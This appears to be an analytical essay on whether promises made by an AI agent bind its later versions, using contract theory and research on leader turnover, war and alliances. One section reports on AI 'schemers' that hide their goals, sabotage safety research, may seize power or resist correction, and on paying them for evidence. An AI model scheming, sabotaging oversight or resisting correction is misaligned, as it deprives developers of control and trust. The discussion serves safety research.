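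Legal responsibility helps B even if A never delivers. Suppose B could recover its 4, after costs, in half the cases where A breaks the promise. At six updates, B would then expect to gain about 1.0 instead of losing 0.2, and could accept a horizon of up to eight updates. The prospect of paying damages should also make the developer less willing to let a new version break the promise.

The developer cannot escape this obligation by changing A, but it can close down, or run out of money before B's case comes to court. It may also have stated in its terms of service that A has no power to make promises. For small promises, suing may cost more than B could recover. Courts also often order payment instead of performance, which does little for B if it needed the service itself.

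### Could AI bind its successors better than governments can?

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI, meaning AI that can match people at almost all relevant mental work, could make institutions far more stable than any in history. Human institutions change because their members die and later members read the founding documents differently. A digital system can store a detailed specification of its goals in many places and correct copying errors. It can also keep copies of the minds that understood those goals and restart them to settle disputes. Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that an institution built this way could pursue the same goals for millions of years.

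Today's agents look less dependable than governments in this respect. Qin and colleagues point out that providers retire and replace models on their own schedules. A developer can also retrain an agent without winning an election or persuading a legislature.

These positions are compatible because they differ in who has control. The institution in *AGI and Lock-In* is meant to stay the same, and the world's main powers have given it the means to defend itself. A has a developer that can overrule it. Exact copying makes A's goals easier to preserve, but gives the developer no reason to preserve them. A's ability to bind its successors therefore depends mainly on who else must consent to a change, as a government's does.

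Copying could still help B if the executor ran on a model with downloadable weights. A trustee could keep those weights and run the same version on the due date, whatever A's developer had done in the meantime. With a closed model, B would depend on the provider to keep that version available. The trustee's copy would still have any faults discovered after the promise was made.

Perfect copying doesn't settle what an unclear promise meant. Jorgensen and Shepsle (1994), in *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project*, describe a coalition that agrees on most of a clean air law. One faction insists on completely protecting unspoiled areas, and the other insists on allowing some pollution there. Unable to compromise, they put both clauses into the law and leave the courts to choose between them. They might also deliberately leave the subject out of the law.

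A's modules could do the same by promising B full capacity while also promising existing customers no disruption. Restarting the original modules would not resolve the conflict, because they never settled which promise takes priority. B should find out how A would handle such a conflict before spending the 4, while the modules are still trying to win B's business.

### When a binding promise prevents a correction

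The more securely a device binds later versions of A, the harder it becomes to correct a mistake. Leskelä says automatic devices lack corrigibility, meaning that people cannot easily intervene when something goes wrong, and gives the example of nuclear warning systems that nearly caused launches because of unusual weather. Suppose A's developer discovers, a week before the due date, that delivering to B would expose other customers' private data. If no later version can break the promise, the developer can't prevent the leak.

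This is a serious objection to binding the model itself, because a rule against retraining A would leave every fault in place, including those unrelated to B. The signed contract largely avoids this problem, because the developer can repair the weights while the promise stands. An executor with some discretion can deal with other cases, for example by serving B from different hardware. The conflict remains when the promised action is harmful.

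For those cases, the power to stop a delivery should be separate from the power to take the benefit back. The developer or an outside safety body could suspend delivery immediately, but the executor would hold the benefit until the developer and a trustee agreed what to do with it. A developer that merely regretted the bargain would then gain little by stopping delivery. The delay would still harm B, and a false alarm could harm B as much as a real one.

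An escape clause with compensation gives B more, because A can cancel only by paying B a fixed sum. Suppose delivery normally costs A 5, but there is a 10% chance that a fault will raise the cost to 30. If A must deliver regardless, its average cost is 7.5. If A can pay B 10 instead, it delivers when there is no fault and pays when there is one, so its average cost falls to 5.5. B receives 10 whenever A cancels, so nobody has to investigate whether the fault was real.

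The sum has to be high enough. If A could cancel by returning B's 4, it always would, because delivery costs at least 5. B would never lose its money, but the promise would be worth nothing to it.

Compensation works less well if the harm falls on someone else. If the fault costs A's other customers 30 and the developer nothing, the developer will spend 5 on a harmful delivery to avoid paying 10. The compensation owed to B then discourages a correction that should happen. An outside body therefore needs the power to stop a dangerous delivery without considering what the developer would owe, and insurance could pay B in such cases. The developer would pay a premium, and the insurer would have to check that the danger was real, since the developer might otherwise use a safety stop to escape a bad bargain.

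The compensation is also a promise. A version of A that chooses not to deliver may not pay either, so the escape clause protects B only if someone outside A's control already holds the money or has guaranteed it.

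## Terms that make a bargain survive a change

Binding A's later versions requires a trustee, a signed contract or a court, and B will often have none of these. B can instead look for terms that each new version has its own reasons to keep, and under which B loses little if a version breaks them.

### Splitting the deal into stages

Suppose the parties split B's cost of 4 and benefit of 10 into six equal stages, with one update in each. B spends 0.67, A's developer updates A, and A then delivers a benefit worth 1.67. If A fails to deliver, B stops. At the usual 15% risk per update, B risks 0.67 at a time for an expected 1.42, a gain of 0.75. B reaches each later stage only if the earlier ones succeeded, so its expected gain from the whole deal is

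0.75 × (1 + 0.85 + 0.85² + … + 0.85⁵) = 3.1.

If the same exchange were a single promise over six updates, B would lose 0.2 on average and end up worse off 62% of the time. The staged deal leaves B worse off only if A fails at the first stage, which has a 15% chance. B also no longer needs to limit how many updates the deal covers, because it only needs each stage to have a better than 40% chance of success.

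Some goods are hard to split. If B must spend the whole 4 at the start but receives the benefit in six parts, its expected gain falls to 1.9. If B can spread its spending but gets nothing useful until the end, as when a half-finished data transfer is useless, the gain falls to 1.0. Even that gain assumes B sees at once when an update has broken the promise. If B finds out only on the due date, it is back to losing 0.2.

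A large set-up cost also exposes B to what economists call hold-up. Once B has spent the 4, a new version of A can demand better terms for the remaining stages, and B may have to agree because it cannot get its money back.

Each stage may also need its own testing and paperwork. The table shows B's expected gain over six updates for different numbers of equal stages.

| Stages | No extra cost | Extra cost of 0.5 per stage |
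|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

With the extra cost, three stages are better than six. At more than 0.75 per stage, the six-stage deal would lose B money.

### The problem of the last stage

These figures assume that A is equally likely to renege however the parties write the deal, but staging may also give A a reason to deliver. Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined two parties who would each send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did. Each is tempted to let the other pay and then keep its own money. If they divide the million into small contributions, neither risks more than one contribution at a time, and a party that cheats loses the other's remaining contributions. A new version of A that feels no obligation to B may still deliver to keep the remaining stages of the deal.

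That reason disappears at the last stage. Suppose A loses 5 in total by delivering and gains 9 from B's work, with both amounts spread evenly over the six stages. At the sixth stage, A already has all of B's work and would be 0.83 better off not delivering. If B foresees this, it will not contribute to the sixth stage. The fifth stage then becomes the last, and the same reasoning rules out each earlier stage in turn, so the deal never begins.

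One solution is to leave the end of the bargain uncertain. *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment* (Pitchford and Snyder, 2004) models a seller who invests in instalments and a buyer who could enjoy the results without paying, with no contract between them. After each instalment, their relationship may end by chance. The buyer pays because the seller would otherwise stop investing. The instalments have to shrink because a buyer with less investment still to come has less to lose by not paying.

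In their example, the relationship has a 10% chance of ending after each instalment, and the ideal total investment is 1. Their formula gives a first instalment of 0.20, a second of 0.11 and a fifth of 0.04. Even so, the parties achieve 70% of the greatest possible gain after one instalment and 91% after five.

Martin and Schlag (2019), in *Split it up to Create Incentives*, object that such a deal may need endless instalments and never quite finishes. They allow a known last stage, provided the person performing it gives up almost nothing by doing so. Their example is a ferryman whose passenger won't pay in advance and has no reason to pay once ashore. The ferryman should cross the river, collect the fare at the dock and only then let the passenger off. The ferryman gives up almost nothing by letting the passenger off, but it matters a great deal to the passenger.

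The stages are designed backwards from the last one, assuming that nobody will cheat for a very small gain. If A ignores gains below about 0.12, six stages can cover the whole deal, with A giving up 2.29, 1.27, 0.71, 0.39, 0.22 and 0.12 in turn. The deal would need a few more stages if A expected an update to cut it short, because A would then value the later stages less.

Under this schedule, B has to risk 1.83 in the first stage instead of 0.67. However, at the same 15% risk per update, B's expected gain rises from 3.1 to 3.9 because the parties complete more of the deal before an update can break it. Equal stages are simple, but they are a poor choice if A's incentives are the main worry and B can withstand the larger first loss.

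To keep its last stage easy, A could finish the work first and then hand over a password that unlocks it. But a later version of A might demand extra payment for the password, so a third party should hold it.

The instalments can grow if B gains collateral as the deal goes on. Pitchford and Snyder describe a model of venture capital in which each instalment adds to the investor's collateral, so the investor's bargaining position improves over time and later instalments can be larger. B would be in a similar position if each stage left it with software it could use without A.

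Carrying out a deal in stages may not capture all its gains. In *Gradualism and irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas studied pairs who raise their cooperation step by step and can never lower it. When payoffs change smoothly, cooperation levels off below the efficient amount, however patient the players are.

Experiments with people support staging, but not Schelling's explanation of it. In *Giving Little by Little* (Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund, 2007), groups of three people received chips that they could keep or put into a shared account. People contributed more when they had four rounds to give than when they had one. They did so even when nobody could see what the others had given, so trust built up in earlier rounds can't be the only reason. An AI agent may not share whatever habit produced this result, so B should rely on the incentives at each stage instead.

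### Checks, deposits and renewal

B can stop in time only if it can tell whether A has delivered. Schelling noted that parties often have to write a bargain around something observable, even when they want something else. A company pays a salesman a commission on sales because it cannot measure his effort. B should likewise ask for 100 hours of computing by Friday rather than "priority treatment", because it could not prove a breach of the vaguer term. A new version of A might still do only what the contract measures, for example by providing the 100 hours when B cannot use them.

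A deposit protects B against the loss that remains. Suppose A's developer leaves money with a third party, who returns it if A delivers and pays it to B if A doesn't. For the single promise over six updates, a deposit of 0.37 is enough to bring B's expected loss to zero, and a deposit of 4 guarantees that B never loses. The third party must be able to judge whether A delivered, so a deposit works best when the contract also makes performance easy to check.

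The parties can also agree that the deal lapses at each update unless both renew it. This protects B from spending more on a promise that A's new version is no longer inclined to keep. B should make renewal depend on a test, a fresh deposit or both, not on the new version's assurances.

Pitchford and Snyder describe similar staged building contracts, used for billions of dollars of American public projects, that a government buyer can end after any stage if the work is poor. But renewal also lets A's developer leave at every update, so B should have recovered its spending by each renewal date.

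### A clause for a change of model

Commercial contracts often contain a change-of-control clause. If another company buys one party, the clause may let the other party end the contract, or may require the other party's consent for the contract to continue. A model-change clause would give B similar rights when A's governing coalition changes, even if the same company still owns A.

The clause has to define which changes require notice. A sensible clause would cover any change to the parts or rules that determine whether A delivers, and would let B pause its spending while it tests the new version. Requiring notice only when the model's name changes would be too narrow, and requiring it for every edit would produce more notices than B could read.

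The value of the notice depends on how B uses it. Suppose B spreads its spending over six updates and the benefit arrives only at the end. If B tests A after each change and leaves only when the new coalition opposes delivery, it can expect to gain 1.0. If B leaves whenever the coalition changes, it also abandons the half of new coalitions that would have delivered, and it can expect to lose 0.8, which is worse than having no clause.

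B could also misuse the clause by treating a harmless update as an excuse to leave a bargain it regretted or to demand a lower price. The developer might then put off useful repairs to avoid reopening its contracts. Letting B leave only after a failed test, and making it pay for work already done, would reduce both problems. The clause does nothing about changes that B never hears of, so it needs monitoring or attestation that would reveal them.

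### How states write promises for their successors

Governments also choose how tightly to bind their successors. A defence pact obliges allies to fight for each other, while a consultation pact obliges them only to talk in a crisis. Mattes (2012) argues in *Democratic Reliability, Precommitment of Successor Governments, and the Choice of Alliance Commitment* that a government is more likely to choose a defence pact if it expects to lose power soon to a successor with different views about the alliance, provided that the drawbacks of binding that successor are not too great. Alliance data from 1945 to 2003 supported this.

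Chiba and colleagues found that democracies often promise less in their alliances. They studied 536 alliances signed between 1815 and 2003, of which 32% required only consultation. For an otherwise typical alliance, the predicted chance of requiring only consultation was 20% if no member was a democracy, 35% if half were, and 55% if all were.

Democracies were also more likely to limit their defence pacts to particular circumstances. Of all defence pacts, 45% had such limits. In the Southeast Asia treaty, for example, the United States promised to fight only against communist aggression, so that it would not have to defend Pakistan against India. Chiba and colleagues argue that democratic leaders face serious political consequences at home for breaking promises, and so avoid making promises they may not want to keep.

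The governments in Mattes's study know what they want but fear their successors will want something else, while the leaders in the other study do not know what their country's interests will be. Likewise, A's developer should bind later versions if it fears they will be short-sighted, and promise less if it does not yet know whether keeping a promise will make sense.

A limited promise is also worth less to its recipient. A consultation pact, for example, does less to deter an enemy. If A offered B a narrower service worth 6 instead of 10, B would need a 67% chance of delivery to break even, instead of 40%. The narrower promise is still an improvement if it raises the chance of delivery from 38% to 90%, since B could then expect to gain 1.4.

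Limited promises may also explain part of the dispute over whether democracies are reliable allies. Chiba and colleagues point out that Gartzke and Gleditsch, in their main analysis, tested whether members of defence pacts joined their allies' wars but did not account for what each treaty required. A democracy could look unreliable for staying out of a war that its treaty did not cover. B could make the same mistake if it judged A's record without reading the terms of A's earlier promises.

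### Deals with AI systems that may be misaligned

Some AI safety researchers have proposed making deals with AIs that may be secretly working against their developers. A schemer is an AI that hides its real goals and behaves well because it would otherwise be caught. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers schemers too weak to have more than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI can expect its developer to replace it with a stronger one that may not share its goals, so it may prefer a modest payment to a rebellion that would almost certainly fail.

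In Redwood Research's central example, the developer promises money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI stops sabotaging safety research, reveals security weaknesses or shows how it has been deceiving people. The foundation releases part of the money as people confirm that the AI has done its part. It invests most of the rest until better tools can show from old records whether the AI cheated. An AI that cares little about the distant future would not accept that delay.

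Imperfect trust can eliminate the gains from trade. Suppose people value the AI's help at 100 and the AI would provide it for 40. If people think the AI has a 60% chance of keeping its side, they should offer at most 60. If the AI thinks it has an 80% chance of being paid, it should ask for at least 50. They can still agree on a price between 50 and 60. But if people expect drift to lower the AI's chance of keeping its side to 45%, they should offer at most 45, which is less than the AI should accept.

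How consistent the AI has to be depends on what people want to buy.

| Purchase | Who must keep to the deal | When people can check |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of misalignment | One instance, once | Usually at once |
| Useful work | Many instances, for days or months | At once for some tasks, years later for others |
| A promise not to seize power | Nearly every instance with a chance to do so, for a long time | Perhaps only when it is too late |

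An AI too inconsistent to keep a long promise can still provide evidence. If each instance (one running copy of the model) independently has a 5% chance of accepting an offer to reveal evidence, asking 100 of them gives a 99% chance that at least one will accept. By contrast, an AI that has a 99.9% chance of resisting each opportunity to seize power has only a 37% chance of resisting 1,000 in a row.

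Evidence that the AI is misaligned may also be the most valuable thing a deal provides. A reply to *Making deals with early schemers* argues that much of the benefit may come from this evidence. People might then be too frightened to use the AI widely, which would limit what else they could get from it.

Evidence of past scheming has to be something people can verify, such as an ability the AI had been hiding, because a harmless model might confess to anything for a reward. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* adds that offering a reward for such evidence could give an AI a reason to scheme and keep proof of it.

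Transformer also reports an early experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it disliked, and in some cases offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. When they offered a deal, Claude accepted more than 75% of the time, and they made the donation. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The result suggests that instances of a model can respond to an offer, but gives little reason to think that they respond because of the payment.

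When a deal buys work from an AI, it is unclear whether one instance can bind the others. Redwood Research suggests putting a short record of the deal into later prompts, or training the AI on documents about the negotiation. It thinks the training would probably work best, in which case training would help preserve a promise rather than threaten it. The short record seems riskier, since Sun and colleagues found that agents often ignored a binding condition when it reached them in a summary. Redwood Research is unsure that either method would work. It warns that an AI might scheme in some contexts and only chase rewards in others, and suggests paying only AIs that are actually scheming and able to help.

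An AI's values may also drift after it makes the deal. Its developer could let it reflect beforehand until its views settle, but it would be hard to tell when they had settled, and later training could still change them. Giving the AI the means to protect its goals would make the promise more stable, but would also help a misaligned AI resist correction. Restricting what the AI thinks about might slow the drift, but would make it somewhat less useful and wouldn't prevent changes caused by a new context.

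Delayed payment creates a problem if the system's values drift. A later version with different values gains nothing by keeping the promise if the foundation will spend the money on what the original version wanted. But the original had less reason to agree if the foundation will spend it on what the later version wants. Paying each version for its own work avoids this problem, which is a reason to prefer short deals that the parties review and renew.

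A developer could also buy a month of honest work from the AI and use it to train a more trustworthy replacement. The AI would probably charge more for this because it would be helping to make itself obsolete. The developer would have to check the work carefully, because hidden sabotage could pass into the replacement.

Short deals work much less well for buying a promise not to seize power. People can buy some of what they need, such as the location of a weakness in their security, but they cannot easily tell whether the AI is hiding another. An AI could also keep its promise through a hundred stages while it was weak, and be paid for each, without showing what it would do once it was strong enough to succeed. It would then have the most to gain by cheating, and the remaining payments might be worth little to it by comparison.

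## When expected change leads to conflict and when it prevents it

If one side expects the other's later leader or version to break a promise, it may refuse the bargain, or it may fight for what it wants while it still can. For states, that fight is war. AI agents or the companies behind them could cash a guarantee, cut off a service or go to court.

Suppose B can get 0.8 in total by fighting A now but won't be able to fight later. A's present leader can hand over m now and promises another 0.5 next period. With probability h, a successor takes over before then and gives nothing. B prefers peace if

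m + 0.5(1 − h) ≥ 0.8.

If the leader can hand over 0.5 now, peace is worth 1 to B when the leader is sure to stay. When the leader is as likely to leave as to stay (h = 0.5), peace is worth only 0.75 to B, so B fights.

| Handed over now (m) | Highest chance of turnover at which B keeps the peace |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 1 |

B never fights after receiving 0.8 up front, however likely a successor is. Turnover therefore causes conflict here only if the present leader cannot hand over enough in advance. Promising more for later helps less. If the leader still handed over 0.5 now but promised 0.8 instead of 0.5 for next period, B would tolerate a turnover risk of up to 0.625. No promise would satisfy B if the successor were certain to arrive.

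Leaders often cannot concede enough in advance to avoid conflict. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, point out that satisfying a strong opponent may take more than everything the two sides can divide today. Leaders then have to promise the rest.

The example makes conflict more likely by assuming that no successor would honour the promise and that B would gain nothing by fighting later. If half of all successors would honour the promise, B would tolerate a turnover risk of 0.8 instead of 0.4 when m is 0.5. If B could still get 0.3 by fighting a successor who gave nothing, it would never fight now, because peace would be worth at least 0.8 at any h. A right to sue or withdraw later can therefore prevent a fight today, even if B never uses it.

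Turnover can prevent conflict instead of causing it if the successor would be more generous. Suppose the present leader can hand over only 0.2 now, so peace under that leader is worth 0.7 to B, and B would fight. If a successor would give 0.8 next period, and h is the chance that the successor takes over, peace is worth 0.7 + 0.3h, and B waits if h is at least a third.

### Whether fighting settles anything

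A successor that can break a promise may also be able to undo the result of a fight. Leventoğlu and Slantchev raise this objection to the usual account of preventive war. By their count, 67 of 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended while both sides could still fight. If the commitment problem remains after such a war, it is hard to see what the fighting achieved.

The objection matters in the example. Suppose B's 0.8 from fighting comes in two equal parts, and a successor would take back the second. Fighting is then worth 0.4 + 0.4(1 − h), which is less than peace at every h when m is 0.5. B has a reason to fight only if the outcome of a fight would bind the successor better than a promise would.

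Wolford (2018), in *Wars of Succession*, models a case in which an expected change of leader leads to war. A foreign state may attack a leader it knows to be peaceful because a hawkish successor would overturn any deal the two negotiated, whereas a sufficiently decisive war protects its settlement from renegotiation. Wolford suggests that this argument could extend the commitment-problem explanation of war to limited wars over fairly low stakes.

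In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model, fighting destroys resources until neither side has much to gain from continuing. Each can then credibly threaten to keep fighting long enough to deter a surprise attack, which makes peace possible. By then, the war may have destroyed more than the prize was worth.

### Helping a leader stay, or forcing one out

So far B has taken h as given. *Incumbents, successors, and crisis bargaining* (Wolford, 2012) lets the outcome of a crisis affect whether the leader stays in office, and lets successors renegotiate what they inherit. A leader who would lose support by making concessions then faces an adversary who is also thinking about the next leader.

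If the successor would be about as resolute as the present leader, the leader's fear of losing office can lead to war by prompting demands that the adversary refuses. If the successor would be more resolute, the adversary may make concessions that would otherwise be unnecessary to keep the present leader in power. If the successor would be less resolute, the adversary may attack to bring down the leader and get better terms sooner.

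In the example, let m and h both be 0.5, so that peace is worth 0.75 to B and fighting 0.8. Suppose a concession to A's leader would reduce h to 0.2. Peace would then be worth 0.9 minus the value of what B concedes, so B should make the concession if it gives up less than 0.1. If it would have to give up more, B fights. Fear of a leader's successor can therefore lead an adversary either to be generous to the present leader or to go to war, depending partly on how much it must concede to keep that leader in office.

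Fear of losing office may also restrain the leader. Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi argue in *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits and the Sustainability of Peace* that this fear makes war less tempting for democratic leaders, but only if they can stand for re-election, because a leader who must leave anyway has no office to protect. The closest AI case is a version with a fixed retirement date, which could not extend its service by behaving well even if its training had made it want to.

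### Testing a new leader

New leaders also make conflict more likely because foreigners don't know how far they will go. In *The Turnover Trap*, Wolford (2007) assumes that successive leaders differ in resolve, that only the leader knows their own resolve, and that the chance of losing office depends on how the leader bargains and how conflicts turn out. Under these assumptions, a new leader has a reason to act tougher than they are, and rivals have a reason to test them.

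Amanda Licht, a political scientist who has worked on the problem with Wolford, explains in Binghamton University's *Turnover test* why this is a trap. Neither side wants to fight, but the rival is tempted by the concessions it could force from a weak leader, and a weak leader fears the demands that would follow if that weakness were exposed.

Suppose a weak leader who gives in loses 1 now and 1 in every later period, because the rival keeps making demands. A leader who resists once loses 3 but persuades the rival to stop. With ten periods left, a weak leader should resist rather than lose 10, but with only two left, the leader should give in and lose 2. The bluff can't always work, because if every weak leader resisted, the rival couldn't use resistance to tell weak leaders from strong ones.

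The trap thus arises only when a leader expects to stay for some time and foreigners don't yet know the leader's intentions. Wu, Licht and Wolford (2021), in *Same as the Old Boss?*, reasoned that only some changes of leader meet both conditions. They then examined disputes between strategic rivals from 1918 to 2007. If new leaders cause the danger, a dispute should be most likely to escalate early in a leader's time in office.

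| New leader | What the theory assumes | Does escalation become less likely over the leader's tenure? |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat with the same coalition | Secure, but foreigners know what to expect | No clear fall |
| Democrat with a new coalition | Secure and unfamiliar | Yes |
| Autocrat with the same coalition | Secure and free to change policy | Yes |
| Autocrat with a new coalition | Unfamiliar, but may not last | No clear fall |

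Bashar al-Assad, who inherited power in Syria from his father in 2000, is an example of an autocrat with the same coalition as his predecessor. Binghamton University also mentions the 2017 Twitter exchanges between Donald Trump, who had succeeded a president from the other party, and Kim Jong-un, who had also inherited power.

These results don't match the alliance evidence, in which new coalitions made autocracies less reliable but not democracies. Here the autocrats in the trap had kept the old coalition, while the democrats had a new one. Knowing that a rival has a new coalition may therefore help predict whether it will keep its promises or whether a dispute with it will escalate, but a new coalition can be a good sign in one case and a bad sign in another.

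Two of the same researchers had earlier found the pattern more broadly. Wu and Wolford (2018), in *Leaders, States, and Reputations*, reported that disputes were more likely to escalate to force soon after a change of leader or of political institutions, and less likely later, provided the states could expect further disputes. Both studies are observational, and leaders who last differ from those who fall quickly, so the decline over time may not come entirely from rivals learning about them.

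Uncertainty may matter less than the direction of change. Research on rivalries since the Second World War found that democratically elected leaders who seemed more hawkish than their predecessors faced a high risk of being challenged by adversaries at first, and that this risk then declined. Hawkishness was measured chiefly by whether the new leader was further to the right. Newcomers who seemed more peaceful did not show this pattern, although adversaries had just as little experience of them. One explanation is that an adversary expects relations with a more peaceful leader to improve and doesn't want to spoil them, but would rather confront a more hawkish one early.

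*Leadership Turnover, Domestic Constraints, and International Conflict* (2026), which draws on evidence from ancient China, proposes a third explanation, that even successors who are strong in absolute terms begin under domestic constraints. A neighbour could exploit this period even if it knew exactly how determined the new ruler was, so better information would not remove the danger.

### Waiting for a better leader

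Powell describes a reason for war that involves no shift in power. Keeping the peace can require an expensive army year after year. If two very patient states together spend 15% of their resources on arms, and a war would destroy only 10%, at least one of them would rather fight and stop paying. In 1953, President Eisenhower thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely might drive the United States to war.

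Robert Schub, a political scientist, argued in 2020 that the prospect of a new leader on the other side can prevent a war. As PoliSciData's *When Leadership Uncertainty Encourages Peace* explains, a state that expects no change of leader may attack to escape the expense of deterrence. A state that expects change may accept a bad peace for now, because the next leader may be cheaper to deter. This can hold even if the expected cost of deterrence does not fall.

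Suppose peace is worth 0.5 to B in each of two periods, but deterring A's present leader reduces that by 0.12, to 0.38. If B fights, it gets 0.4 in that period and in any later one. B therefore gets 0.8 by fighting now and 0.78 by waiting a period and then fighting, so if the leader is sure to stay, B fights now.

Now suppose that a successor arrives with probability h, and that it is equally likely to need no deterrence or twice as much. The average cost of deterrence is still 0.12. But B would live in peace with the harmless successor, gaining 0.5, and fight the dangerous one, gaining 0.4. Waiting is worth 0.78 + 0.05h, so B waits if h is at least 0.4.

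This is the reverse of the opening example, in which B fought once h rose above 0.4. One reason is that B can now fight later. Without that option, waiting would be worth only 0.76, and uncertainty about A's next leader would give B no reason to wait.

Schub tested the argument on rival states, using military spending to measure how costly peace was and past leadership turnover to estimate how much turnover rivals could expect. The World reports that when an adversary spent heavily on its military, two changes of leader there in the previous ten years lowered a state's chance of going to war with it by about 2 percentage points a year. When spending was low, turnover had no measurable effect.

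A difference of 2 percentage points can add up. If the annual risk of war fell from 5% to 3%, for example, the chance of a peaceful decade would rise from 60% to 74%. The result is also compatible with the turnover trap, because a rival may hold back while it waits for a new leader and then test that leader.

Change can help end hostilities already under way. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* (2018) used the CHISOLS data on leaders' supporting coalitions and found that a rivalry became much more likely to end after a new coalition took over. But *A certain gamble* (2023) argues that such research often mixes up new leaders or coalitions with deeper reforms, and that only a change in governing institutions should end a rivalry. A conciliatory leader can change policy, but the next leader may change it back.

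In civil wars, a more familiar successor seems better able to overcome commitment problems. *Changing horses in midstream* found that a new government leader could help bring about negotiations and a settlement if the leader came from inside the ruling coalition. An outsider may be more willing to abandon a failing war, but rebels have less idea what an outsider will do once they lay down their arms.

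### Before and after an AI update

None of this evidence comes from AI systems, so it applies to them only by analogy. An AI update is in some ways easier to study, because a developer may announce its date in advance and a counterpart can sometimes test the new version before relying on it.

Announcing a change can provoke the conflict the announcement was meant to avoid. Suppose A owes B a benefit worth 10, and B holds a guarantee that it can cash today for 8, which would end the deal. A's developer then announces two updates before the due date. If each update carries the usual 15% risk of breaking the promise, waiting is worth only about 7.2 to B, so B cashes the guarantee. A loses the relationship even if both new versions would have kept the promise.

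A could prevent this by delivering a part worth 2.8 before the updates. B would then expect about 8.0 from waiting, enough to match the guarantee. Without an early delivery, the developer has a reason not to disclose its updates, which would leave B worse informed. A clause that requires notice of a change therefore works better if it also requires A to deliver something before the change.

B's choice also depends on whether it would keep what it gains by acting early. If B downloads the data it was promised, a later version of A can't take them back. But if B gets only temporary access to A's service, the next version may cut it off again, and B will have started a dispute for little benefit.

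The system facing replacement may also have reason to act early. The schemer that Redwood Research describes would gain more from payment before its replacement than from a promise that a successor with other goals would have to keep.

The closest parallel to Schub's result is B waiting for a better version of A. Checking A's work is a burden on B, as an expensive army is on a state. If A's developer updates often, B may tolerate heavy checking for another month because the next version might need less. B has more reason to leave now if the developer never updates. The argument works only if B can still leave later on reasonable terms, since the next version might be worse.

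B may also test a new version, for example by making an unreasonable demand to see whether it gives way. If anyone can buy access to A's new model, B can try a thousand versions of the demand on it in private without starting a real dispute, which B could not do with a head of state. That should weaken the turnover trap, which depends on foreigners having no safe way to learn a leader's resolve. The protection is incomplete because the model may behave differently in a test, and a rival could use the same access to find the demand that works best.

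A new version of an AI system may have no reason of its own to bluff. But its developer might instruct each new version to refuse the first few demands, even reasonable ones, so that others don't learn to press for concessions after every update.

### Successors that cannot back down

A successor that follows its instructions too faithfully can also cause conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that credible commitments could let several parties lock in demands that cannot all be met. In its example, two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may bind their successors before learning of the other's commitment, and the demands would total 120%.

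*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out how this could happen. The model divides an encounter between two AIs at the point when each knows the other's bargaining procedure. Before that point, each decides what to commit to and when, what to find out about the other's commitments, and how to prepare. Afterwards, they make demands and either agree or follow whatever policy each has chosen for a failure to agree, which may be conflict.

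At this early stage, an AI can make a partial commitment instead of fixing its demand. For example, it can leave the remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory. It can also refuse to receive news of the other side's commitments. The other AI then gains less by committing first, because a commitment can't influence an agent that doesn't know about it. But if both AIs do this, neither will notice that they are heading for conflict.

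Suppose the resource is worth 1. If neither AI binds its successor, they split it equally. If only one does, it gets 0.6 and the other accepts 0.4. If both do, they fight and get 0.2 each. Binding a successor is the better choice if the other AI is less than one-third likely to do the same. If each puts that chance at 20%, both bind their successors and they fight. DiGiovanni's model allows for this kind of mistake because the AIs in it need not predict each other correctly.

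One remedy is to make the demand conditional, so that a successor drops it if it finds that the other side has made an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this is enough, because an AI might expect the other side to exploit such a clause by demanding more, and so keep its own demand unconditional.

The centre is instead studying safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. For instance, two AIs could keep their demands but agree to a less destructive form of conflict if those demands clash. Neither would have to accept the other's idea of a fair split.

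Making conflict less destructive may encourage higher demands, though. Suppose such a clause raises each side's payoff from a clash from 0.2 to 0.35. An AI now gains by binding its successor to demand 60% unless the other AI is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If each AI binds its successor with exactly the probability that leaves the other indifferent, the chance of a clash rises from one in nine to four in nine, and each AI's average payoff falls from 0.47 to 0.43, even though each clash does less damage. The centre recognises this danger and expects AIs to accept such a clause only if doing so gives the other side no reason to raise its demands.

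DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. These are strong assumptions for agent A, whose developer can rewrite its instructions. As the devices for binding later versions improve, the assumptions become more realistic and the danger of incompatible demands grows. Before binding a successor to a bargaining position, a developer should therefore decide what the successor may do if the other side has done the same.

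The centre thinks advanced AIs will probably find such fallbacks on their own, unless they or their developers have already ruled them out by mistake. For example, a rule that an AI may never change its values without human approval could stop it from adopting a safer bargaining policy when it cannot reach anyone to approve the change. The centre plans to test whether current models endorse such commitments. So far it has found informally that most models reason poorly about the subject, even with plenty of background.
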